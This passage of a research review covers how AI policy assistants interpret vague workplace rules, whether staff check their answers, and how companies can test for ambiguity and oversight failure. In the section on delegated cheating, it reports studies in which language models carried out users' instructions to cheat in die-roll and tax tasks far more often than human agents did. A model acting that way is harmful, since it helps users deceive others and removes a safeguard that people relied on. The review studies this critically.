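The later steps have some indirect support. A search that matches questions to passages by meaning would probably rank a template about supplier dinners above the gift rule itself, because the template resembles the question more closely. Some evidence also suggests that an earlier decision can steer a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a legal case and found that precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment behaved similarly, while professional judges did the opposite. But decision-makers are supposed to follow court precedent, and nobody knows whether a model would give less weight to a stray template, which has no such status.

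The chain is easiest to break where documents enter the tool. GOV.UK Chat searches only published guidance, so a civil servant's email can't get in unless somebody publishes its contents. A company that points its assistant at a shared drive has no such barrier.

Readings could become settled this way long before AI. A manager's email could become a template too, but it carried her name, and colleagues knew she didn't work in the legal department. Text copied from an AI assistant may look as if it came from the policy.

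### Five models and 56 principles

The best evidence that models interpret the same rule differently comes from research on how developers train them. The AI company Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers against a list of written principles, and the developer trains a model on the results. The principles use open-ended words such as "harmful", which the model has to interpret.

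In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, on universal equality and on acting solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

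One dissenter was enough for a conversation to count as a disagreement. If each of five models independently gave the less common answer 13 per cent of the time, they would fail to agree in about half of cases, so the "more than half" result is compatible with fairly modest differences. The 85 per cent figure is harder to explain that way, because five people answering by tossing coins would fail to agree about 94 per cent of the time.

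All five models also tended to read principles broadly, although most read a few principles more narrowly. The researchers selected cases in which narrow and broad readings led to opposite answers, then checked which reading each model followed without guidance. An organisation that wants narrow readings therefore can't assume it will get them without giving the model guidance.

He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell all five models how to read, using 12 strategies modelled on those of judges, such as keeping to the literal wording or following the rule's purpose. They tested this on the five principles that had caused the most disagreement. For every principle, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no strategy. Which strategies helped depended on the principle. Many helped with one about not making assumptions about the user, but only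 a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy was to rewrite the principles. One model judged each case 12 times, once under each reading strategy, and a smaller model revised the wording to bring the 12 verdicts closer together. The researchers measured disagreement as the entropy of the yes-or-no verdicts, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that are yes. Entropy is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. One differing verdict among 12 gives about 0.41. The table shows the average entropy across 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

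| Original principle (shortened) | Rewritten principle (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
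| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but three of the five rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture, and a reply about baking a cake arguably fails to "oppose" torture but clearly doesn't promote it. Part of the new agreement may therefore come from a rule that requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions chosen. Even so, He and colleagues use the torture principle as an example of how a rewrite can change what a rule requires, and they warn that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule's author intended.

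The rewriting test also used a single judge model, so it doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording.

### Agents with a real returns policy

Principles such as "benefit humanity" are much vaguer than most office rules. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary policy, Amazon's rules for returning goods. One clause requires goods to be in "original or unused condition" but doesn't say what that means. In one of the paper's cases, a customer has tested a pair of headphones for two hours, kept all the packaging, and wants to return them.

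The researchers wrote 40 such cases, each with at least two defensible outcomes, and paired each with ten simulated customers to make 400 scenarios. A model acting as the customer-service agent talked to the customer, looked up the order, then settled the request. It could refund all or part of the price, offer a gift card or a replacement, refuse, or pass the case to a person. The customer could also give up.

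All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2 per cent of scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3 per cent. The researchers also ran 98 of the scenarios three times with each model. Another model scored how well the policy supported the outcomes in the main test.

| Model | Two runs of the same scenario ended the same way | Policy support for the outcome (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% | 3.81 |
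| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.7% | 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 3.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6% | 3.43 |

The 4.2 per cent figure counts agreement among four models, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in the table, which compare two runs at a time. Agreement between pairs of models is a fairer comparison. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which come from the same company, agreed in 21.1 per cent of the repeated scenarios. That is close to the rate of about 20 per cent at which two outcomes picked at random from all the models' decisions in the main test would match. Yet the two models received almost the same score for policy support. If the scores are sound, the two models usually reached different outcomes that the policy supported about equally well.

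Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They ran 60 candidates three times each and kept all 35 whose outcome varied, but only five whose outcome didn't. The percentages therefore describe hard cases and would overstate how often an assistant's decision varies on an ordinary return. The simulated customer also said different things on each run, which could change the result. None of the four models tested is a leading model today.

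Human annotators didn't find the cases easy either. They read the policy and ten of the cases, and ticked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. They ticked about four outcomes per case on average, and in nine of the ten cases they disagreed about at least one. Because they were judging plausibility rather than deciding a return, the exercise doesn't show how consistently trained staff would act.

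The models referred the case to a person in 16 per cent of scenarios, and customers gave up in another 8 per cent. In roughly three-quarters, the model settled the matter itself, although every case depended on an unclear clause and escalation was available. Deciding isn't always wrong, since a shop can't refer every used pair of headphones to a manager, but these agents usually didn't treat an unclear clause as a reason to stop.

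The operator's instructions also affected the outcomes. Agents told to be direct refused significantly more returns than agents told to be very helpful, and the pattern held in all four models. The instructions differed in more than tone, since the "very helpful" one allowed small exceptions and the "direct" one demanded strict adherence to policy. Even so, whoever writes a line about an assistant's manner, who in a company could easily be someone in IT, may be deciding how strictly it applies a rule.

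Finally, the researchers added a definite rule for each unclear clause and repeated 80 of the scenarios. Average scores for policy adherence rose by 0.26 on the five-point scale. A version that ordered the agent to reach certain outcomes did worse than the clarified policy, because the orders sometimes contradicted the agent's reasoning. The researchers do not report whether the models agreed with each other more often.

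### When the wording of the question changes

Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, tested how much a model's interpretation depends on how the question is worded. He took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's work and generated 2,000 paraphrases of the question for each, where they had used 20. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that answers varied considerably with the wording across different models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer.

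Purushothama and colleagues' study of insurance scenarios reached the same conclusion about wording as Choi, though it extended his work with new cases and didn't repeat his exact test. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), the workshop version of their study, adds that training models to follow instructions brought their judgements only slightly closer to those of humans.

The 1,338 human participants could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide", while the models had to choose between two options. The researchers limited the models' choices to make the answers measurable, but this also removed the option that a person would use for an unclear policy. A company removes the same option if it tells its assistant to begin every answer with yes or no.

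An assistant that can say "this is unclear" still has to recognize when that is true. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight federal appeal cases was ambiguous. Its answer differed from the court's in four. Eight cases and one old model can't establish how often models disagree with courts on this, but an operator would be unwise to assume that a model can tell when a question is open.

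Lock-in can still happen despite the inconsistency in these results. An assistant that allows the dinner on Monday and forbids it on Tuesday hasn't given "modest" a fixed meaning, but each employee usually sees one answer, so the matter is closed for her. If somebody then copies one of those answers into a template, that reading may spread while the others vanish. Because the answers vary, which reading gets locked in is more a matter of luck.

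### Reduce the disagreement or refer it to someone

He et al. treat disagreement between models as a fault to reduce. Gur-Arieh et al. reply directly to them that when models disagree in 85 per cent of cases about what benefits humanity, the principle contains a choice on which reasonable people differ. They argue that an identifiable person should make that choice in a way that others can contest. They would worry even more if every model had agreed, because nobody would notice that a choice had been made.

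The two papers' positions are closer than this suggests. He and colleagues say that open wording can be a legitimate trade-off and that they don't want to eliminate it entirely. They worry that AI training has nothing like an appeal court to check how a model uses the freedom that open wording gives it.

Neither position fits disagreement that comes from the models' own instability. If a model changes its answer about an insurance policy when "yes or no" becomes "no or yes", the cause is the order of the options rather than a rival reading of the policy. GPT-OSS-120B gave matching answers in fewer than a third of repeated runs, and different interpretations of "unused" seem unlikely to explain that. An organisation can reduce this kind of variation without losing anything of value. It could measure the variation by putting each question to the same model several times, in several wordings,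 before comparing the answers with those of other models or of staff.

For the disagreement that remains, it helps to ask whether the policy owner cares which reading is adopted. Suppose a rule says staff must claim expenses "within 30 days" but doesn't say whether the period starts with the trip or the payment. The finance department may be happy with either, as long as everyone gets the same deadline. In that case, He and colleagues are right, and the department should pick one reading and write it down. They are also right whenever the policy owner has already ruled, since any answer that departs from the ruling is a mistake.

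"Modest" is different because defining it means choosing between the company's aims. A low limit protects the company against suspicion of bribery, while a higher one lets sales staff entertain clients as their competitors do. If software rewrote the rule to minimise disagreement, it would favour whichever version was easiest to apply, and the choice between aims would look like an improvement in drafting. In this case, Gur-Arieh and colleagues are right that someone with authority must choose. That person may decide to keep the word open and have staff ask about each case, which would count as failure on a measure of consistency.

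The same measurements can serve both purposes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention a proposal for moderating online content in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the post goes to the people who write the policy. Conflicting answers about a gift rule could likewise go to the legal department. This would catch some open questions but miss any term that the model always reads in the same debatable way.

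### A study that could show whether readings harden

A company introducing an assistant could test for lock-in at fairly low cost. Before the launch, its policy owners would choose perhaps 40 questions that the rules leave open and record the readings they consider legitimate. A sample of staff would then answer the same questions without the tool. The company would give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its offices at launch and to the rest a year later.

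If the tool settles open meanings, staff in offices that have it should come to agree with each other, and with the tool's readings, more than staff elsewhere do. Suppose that before the tool's launch, 60 per cent of staff think the dinner is allowed. Two people picked at random would then disagree 48 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent think so a year later, two people would disagree about 10 per cent of the time.

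Staff might agree only because they are following the tool's current answer, so to test for lock-in the company would also need to see what happens when that answer changes. For low-stakes questions where the policy owner would accept either reading, the company could have the assistant give one reading in some offices and the other elsewhere. After six months, the assistant would tell everyone that both readings are acceptable. If staff in each office kept to the reading they had heard first, that would be strong evidence of lock-in. If they went back to disagreeing much as they had before the launch, lock-in in people's minds would be a minor worry for rules of that kind.

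To test the middle steps of the chain, the researchers would also have to search templates and source documents for wording taken from the assistant's answers. Searching private emails would be more intrusive, and in some countries the company would need to consult employee representatives first. Templates and source documents may be enough, since a reading that stays in one person's inbox can't get back into the tool.

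## Whether staff still check, and who takes the blame

The search-tool view holds only if the employee still decides for herself whether the dinner is modest. She could instead read the assistant's yes and accept the invitation without thinking about whether it is. Or she could suspect that the dinner is improper, accept it anyway, and keep the answer in case anyone asks.

Failing to check the tool's answer and using it as cover are separate problems. An employee who has stopped checking doesn't see anything wrong with the dinner, so a warning about suppliers who are bidding for contracts might help her. An employee who wants cover may already see the problem, and a better answer won't change what she does unless the company makes clear that she is still responsible for her choice. Managers can also use the tool as cover, by saying "the system says no" to refuse an expense claim without having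 to defend the refusal.

### Why people might stop checking or cite the tool

Checking takes the employee's time, and most of the benefit goes to someone else. If a check takes 20 minutes and the assistant is wrong one time in ten, she spends more than three hours for every mistake she finds. Her manager sees only that she works slowly. Staff appraisals may also reward speed far more than accuracy, as they did at the Canadian tax agency. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has similarly said that people who oversee software "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

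Departing from the assistant's answer also carries a risk that following it doesn't, because the company keeps a log.

| | The assistant was right | The assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | Nothing happens | She can say that she asked |
| She departed from it | She ignored recorded advice | Probably nobody notices |

Before the company had an AI assistant, an employee who misjudged whether the rules allowed a dinner had only made a mistake. Now she may also have gone against written advice, so following the assistant's answer is safer for her even when she doubts it.

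US lawyers have strong reasons to check citations produced by AI. Citing an invented case risks a fine and public embarrassment, and it usually takes only minutes to find out whether a case exists. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that the number of invented citations in court filings is growing steadily. Some lawyers evidently don't check even when they face the penalty personally, though the growth doesn't prove that lawyers check less than they used to, since more of them now use AI. They also can't safely assume that newer models invent fewer citations. In a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 drafting requests, GPT-5.1 invented citations significantly more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

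### Whether people trust a machine more than an expert

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when checking it would have shown it was wrong. Researchers tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published together in 2023. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second.

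A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same null result. It also found that people followed advice selectively, when it fit a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no automation bias and didn't follow advice selectively. The researchers ran the experiment shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and civil servants may differ from the public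 for other reasons.

The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in a human expert, so these null results could also occur if people accepted advice from both without thinking. Similarly, staff who trust a policy assistant as much as the company's lawyer show no special bias towards machines, but they are still making a mistake if the assistant is wrong more often than the lawyer.

The stereotype result could matter for managers. A manager who distrusts one of her sales staff might accept the assistant's answer without checking when it goes against his expense claim, but look up the rule when it favours him. Her decisions would then be biased even if the assistant treated everyone identically.

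### Caseworkers and a chatbot

The closest test of people checking a language model's answers about rules comes from social services in the US. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) examines how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of caseworkers at non-profit organisations, who help clients apply for food stamps and other benefits. The researchers built a benchmark of 770 questions about the rules. Nava, the company that developed the chatbot, says 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions based on real clients' experiences in the study's randomised trial.

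Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. If that is a relative gain, a caseworker who had been right half the time would now be right 70 per cent of the time. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food stamps, summarises the trial more cautiously, saying that such chatbots can help with factual questions "when they are accurate".

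An organisation also can't tell from a higher average whether its staff are checking the tool's answers. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a group of caseworkers who copy every answer will get 80 right. A second group might check the answers and correct ten of the 20 mistakes, but wrongly reject ten good answers, and so also get 80 right. To tell the groups apart, the organisation would have to look separately at the questions the chatbot got wrong. Caseworkers' confidence in Asylum Policy Search doesn't show whether they check its answers either.

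The chatbot's developers also ran a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles workplaces, where use tended to decline. Staff who gradually stop using a tool aren't relying on it too heavily, but they may be missing its benefits. The decline doesn't show whether staff who kept using the chatbot checked its answers.

### Whether citations and explanations help

Operators often add sources and explanations so that users can check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment with 308 people, suggests that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. Sources made participants less likely to accept a wrong answer, and so did explanations that contradicted themselves.

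Without either, participants agreed with wrong answers 78.2 per cent of the time and with correct ones 67.2 per cent of the time. They also spent less time on the wrong answers, about 53 seconds compared with 63. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so that the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones, and the 78 per cent figure is therefore no guide to everyday use. But rules can also make a wrong answer look plausible, as in the swimming scholarship example, where the natural answer to the tax tool's question could be the wrong one.

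Citations also help only if someone reads them and they support the answer. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they always do.

A more promising approach is for the AI to set out the evidence for and against the options and leave the choice to the user. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared this "evaluative" AI with a conventional assistant that recommended one option and explained why. Participants had to choose which legal provision applied to illegal online content, as part of reporting it under the EU's Digital Services Act. When the AI made a mistake, people with the evaluative version still chose the right provision in 74 per cent of 150 trials, compared with 46 per cent of 150 trials with the conventional one.

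The odds of a correct choice were about ten times higher when the AI's error was out of scope than when it was a near miss, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval about 4 to 28). Near misses are the more likely problem with a gift rule. Staff would notice an answer about parking permits, but might not notice one that used the limit for hospitality from clients when the hospitality came from a supplier.

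*Confirmation bias* (2025) found some support for the same approach on general questions. Participants who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong than those who saw none. This result came from an exploratory analysis, and the approach gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people who researched the question online became more confident in the system's answers even when those answers were wrong. Telling staff to "check before you act" may therefore do little if they look mainly for text that agrees with what they have just read.

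For the £90 dinner, an evaluative assistant would give the arguments for and against calling it modest, and say that the most important fact is whether the supplier is bidding. This answer would take longer to read than "yes", but it would be much harder to use as an excuse, because an employee couldn't claim that the tool had told her to go.

People may check AI output more after finding errors in it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of AI tools and law students in India, found that students who had encountered several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. The study treats this as preliminary evidence that checking is often a reaction to such encounters. But students who check more will also discover more invented citations, which could explain the difference instead.

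The study's test of the tools shows that a model's own confidence is a poor guide to what needs checking. Meta AI's rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7 per cent, compared with 15.0 per cent for Perplexity and 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT. Meta AI often made these errors by applying rules that had since been amended, and it rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

### Cheating with a vague instruction

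While the experiments above concern people who fail to notice an error, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines people who could gain from one. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and received one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid 60 cents. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to hand the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

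| How participants reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for it to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people feel bad about cheating, and that a vague instruction makes them feel less bad. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without having to face what she is doing as she would if she typed "if I roll a one, report a six".

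The 15 per cent figure depends partly on how the researchers defined honesty. They counted anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy as a partial cheat, which makes "85 per cent cheated" sound worse than it was. But the pattern also held when they measured the size of the reported rolls, so the definition doesn't account for the result.

This finding applies only partly to questions about rules. An employee who asks whether she may accept a dinner isn't telling a machine to act for her. She also types in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions that way, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the level seen with explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a later experiment on declaring income for tax, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, intending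 a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average and a person to declare 85.0 per cent.

An operator's written instructions are a closer counterpart to the dial. A sales director who would never write "approve improper hospitality" might well ask for an assistant that is "commercially minded" about hospitality. The director has not told the assistant to break the rule and does not need to know exactly how it will interpret "modest". Such a vague instruction distances the director from the result, and the DOGE official who called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step" was claiming the same kind of distance.

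The same experiments suggest that a company loses a safeguard when it replaces a person with a model. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die-roll experiment. Adding an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to the end of the user's instruction reduced cheating most, while general reminders about fairness had much less effect. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but a company should still test whether its assistant would refuse, as a compliance officer might, when an employee asks for wording that makes a doubtful dinner look acceptable.

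### The moral crumple zone

Citing the tool moves blame away from a person, but blame can also move onto one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, while the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control.

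One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

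Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but argues that blaming human error leaves out the people who designed a control room without the right gauge and the managers who had known for weeks that the pipe was causing problems.

The employee with the dinner invitation could end up in a similar position. Suppose the search misses the annex that defines "hospitality", and the assistant gives a confident yes with a link to the main rule. She opens the link, sees "modest hospitality" and goes to the dinner. If the company then disciplines her for failing to check, it punishes her for missing a definition that its own system failed to find. A notice telling staff to verify every answer makes this outcome more likely, because the company can cite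 the notice as proof that she had a duty to check.

The comparison is limited because the operators had minutes to interpret conflicting alarms, whereas the employee can phone the legal department. Elish also chose well-known accidents to explain an idea, so her cases can't show how often operators take blame they don't deserve. In an office, rank probably affects who gets blamed, though nobody appears to have measured this. People may accept a director's explanation that she relied on the official tool, but tell a junior colleague that she should have read the policy.

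### Green's objection to oversight duties

A rule that requires staff to check a tool's output could do harm if they often miss errors and then take the blame for them. Green (2021) makes this argument about governments. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, and that by relying on it anyway, the policies make tools seem more legitimate than they are.

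When a critic says that a tool makes too many mistakes, the agency replies that a person reviews every case, which usually ends the argument. If the review doesn't work, the mistakes continue and the official who signed the decision takes the blame, while the agency and its supplier have avoided the question of whether to use the tool at all.

Some of the policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers can overrule the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Green doubts that writing these conditions into a policy makes them happen. A company can tell an employee not to rely too much on the assistant, but the experiments on wrong answers suggest that she may not know when she is.

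He would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

A company has no electorate, so the second stage would need a substitute, such as its board or employee representatives. The demand for evidence is easy to apply to a company. Before it says that "staff remain responsible for checking answers", it could give 50 employees a set of answers with known mistakes and see how many they find. If they find few, the safeguard doesn't work, and the company can narrow the tool's scope or pay for proper review.

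### When a reviewer can work

Green's objection is strongest against oversight that exists only on paper. The natural reply is to name a reviewer and give her enough time and authority to disagree. Green acknowledges a counter-example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they overrode many of the errors. They were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

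They had information from outside the tool, which many users of policy assistants lack. They had heard what the caller said and could look at the family's records, so a score that didn't fit stood out. A lawyer who reviews the assistant's yes by reading only the passages it retrieved would have no outside information to check it against. She needs the full rule, any earlier rulings, and the facts about the supplier. It may also help her to write down her own view before she sees the assistant's.

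Giving the reviewer enough time is the most expensive condition to meet. If an assistant gives 5,000 answers a month and a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking them all would occupy more than ten full-time lawyers, so the company has to choose which answers the reviewer reads. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of legal citations, found that accepting an answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed halved the number of wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct answers. The paper presents this as a way to direct a lawyer's reading towards likely errors, not to replace it. Half the wrong citations still got through, so the reviewer should also read some answers on which the models agreed.

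For a reviewer to have authority, and not just permission to click "reject", her decision has to stand unless someone senior to her gives reasons for reversing it, and her appraisal shouldn't suffer because she slows things down. She should also find out how her decisions turned out, since she has little chance to improve if she never learns which were wrong. Without these conditions, naming a reviewer only determines in advance who takes the blame.

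Most everyday questions will never reach such a person. For those, the best protection may be an assistant that sets out both sides of an unclear point, together with a promise to protect staff who follow its answers in good faith. The promise would reduce their need to cover themselves against blame, but also their reason to check the answers. A company could limit it to low-value questions, such as dinner expenses, where an occasional mistake costs less than checking.

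### Override rates and planted errors

No organisation appears to have published the figures that would show whether staff check a policy assistant in daily use. The simplest is the override rate, the share of answers staff depart from, but it can mislead on its own. If an assistant gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, staff who override exactly those 50 have an override rate of 5 per cent, but so do staff who override 50 at random, who would catch only two or three of the mistakes. A rate close to zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that staff accept anything. The company needs separate override rates for right and wrong answers, so somebody has to establish independently which answers were wrong.

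Planting errors solves that problem. The company would slip a few answers it knows to be wrong into live use and count how many of them staff question. The caseworker trial comes nearest to this, but its participants were answering hypothetical questions for researchers, with no client waiting or target to meet.

The company would have to prevent harm, for example by planting errors only in low-stakes answers and correcting each one before anyone acts on it. It should tell staff about the test, without saying which answers are false, and promise not to use the results against individuals. The warning would probably make people more careful than usual, so the result would be a best case. The test also needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If staff catch 30 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46 and 74 per cent.

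To learn whether people cite the tool as cover, which planted errors can't reveal, the company could ask a random half of its managers to record their own decision and reasons before they see the assistant's answer. If managers in the other half approved many more doubtful claims, and gave the assistant's answer as their reason, the tool would be changing what they were willing to approve. The company could also compare how it treats employees who followed a wrong answer with how it treats those who rejected a right one. If it punishes only the second group, staff have a good reason to stop disagreeing with the assistant.

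## How answers can be reviewed before errors spread

A company can fix an assistant most easily before anyone uses it, because one ruling then serves everybody who asks. But the company has to know which clauses need a ruling, and the people who wrote them are badly placed to tell. *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a talk by Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. He recalled that when Facebook first sent nudity moderation to contractors in India, its rules told them to remove anything "sexually explicit", and they began deleting photos of people kissing and holding hands. He also recalled asking 12 employees with a year's experience to decide, without conferring, which suspected images of child abuse to report. They agreed about 40 per cent of the time.

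### Finding the clauses that people read differently

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) set out a method for finding such clauses. They define ambiguity as disagreement about what a rule means for particular cases. Their measure, DELTA, compares several wordings of a rule, so a company with only one gift rule would need to draft alternatives. Alongside "modest hospitality", it might try "hospitality worth up to £75 a head" and "hospitality that would not embarrass the company in a newspaper".

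A language model (GPT-5 in the paper) takes two of the wordings at a time and writes cases that comply with one and violate the other. For example, a £40 lunch from a supplier in the week before a contract award passes the £75 test but might look terrible if a newspaper reported it. These cases tend to fall on the points where readers disagree.

The method then needs varied raters, which the same model generates in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A company might pair a sales director with an auditor. A model expands each identity into a short paragraph about that person's values, then judges every case as that person would. Real people can do the judging instead.

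Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who says that the rule permits the dinner and doesn't prohibit it scores 1, and one who says the opposite scores 0. Someone who answers no to both, because the rule doesn't seem to cover the case, scores 0.5. If *m* is the average score, the disagreement on that case is

*d* = 4*m*(1 − *m*)

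The value *d* is twice the chance that two verdicts drawn at random conflict, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 18 of 30 raters say that "modest hospitality" permits the £90 dinner and 12 say that it prohibits it. Then *m* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.96. If only one rater misreads the limit under the £75 wording, *d* falls to about 0.13. The DELTA score for a wording is the average of *d* over all the cases.

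That average can hide disagreement about an important case. If raters split evenly on one case in 20 and agree on the rest, the wording scores only 0.05, although the disputed case might be an important one, such as the bidder's lunch. A case scores the maximum of 1 either when raters split evenly or when they all agree that the rule doesn't settle it. The formula separates these two situations, because one part of the score comes from raters who can't decide and the other from raters who decide differently. The legal department should therefore read the results case by case. It can't set a pass mark, because scores are comparable only when the cases and raters are the same.

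### How well the measure works

To test the simulated raters, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a strict legal test for incitement. They paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. For each policy, 10 Republicans, 10 Democrats and 10 independents, all Americans, judged all 20 cases.

The simulated raters' ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The researchers call this moderate. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 20 policies. If those were a random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.77. Still, the simulation did much better than asking a model how ambiguous each policy was or counting the concrete words in each one.

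A second test used 20 policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but were designed to produce agreement, and ten sounded precise but were designed to divide people. DELTA ranked the ten designed to produce agreement as the least ambiguous, whereas models that rated the text directly got the order nearly backwards. The researchers built this set to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they don't claim that DELTA would do well on a set designed to expose its own weaknesses. But ordinary rules can also sound more precise than they are. For example, two managers applying the rule "No hospitality from active bidders" could disagree about whether a supplier becomes an active bidder when it asks for the documents or when it submits a price.

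The human test used real controversies, so nobody has yet checked whether the cases GPT-5 writes reveal the disagreements people actually have. The researchers did find that the simulated ranking stabilizes with few cases and raters, although a stable ranking can still be wrong. On the campus policies, ten cases and ten simulated raters gave nearly the same order as the full set, with an average correlation of 0.87.

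It is practical for an organisation to test its most important clauses with real staff. The American participants took a median of 18 minutes to judge 20 cases under two policies. At that rate, 30 employees could judge 20 cases under the gift rule in about four and a half working hours in total. A company could use simulated raters to narrow a long rulebook to perhaps a dozen suspect clauses, then give those to people.

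### Rulings and test questions

How a policy owner should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, by Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, distinguishes three sources of disagreement among people who label AI outputs: mistakes, unclear wording and differing values. If some raters overlooked that the £90 was per head, the company needs clearer test cases. If they disagreed about whether "hospitality" includes the taxi home, the legal department can add a definition. If they disagreed about whether sales staff should entertain clients as lavishly as competitors do, someone with authority has to decide before better drafting can help.

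The policy owner may prefer to keep the word because its vagueness let two departments agree on the rule. Dong and colleagues looked for this benefit in four public online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with more ambiguous statements, and ambiguity made little difference among those who disagreed. These findings weaken the assumption that vague wording produces agreement, but they are correlations based on simulated ambiguity scores, and managers bargaining over a rule may behave differently from the public.

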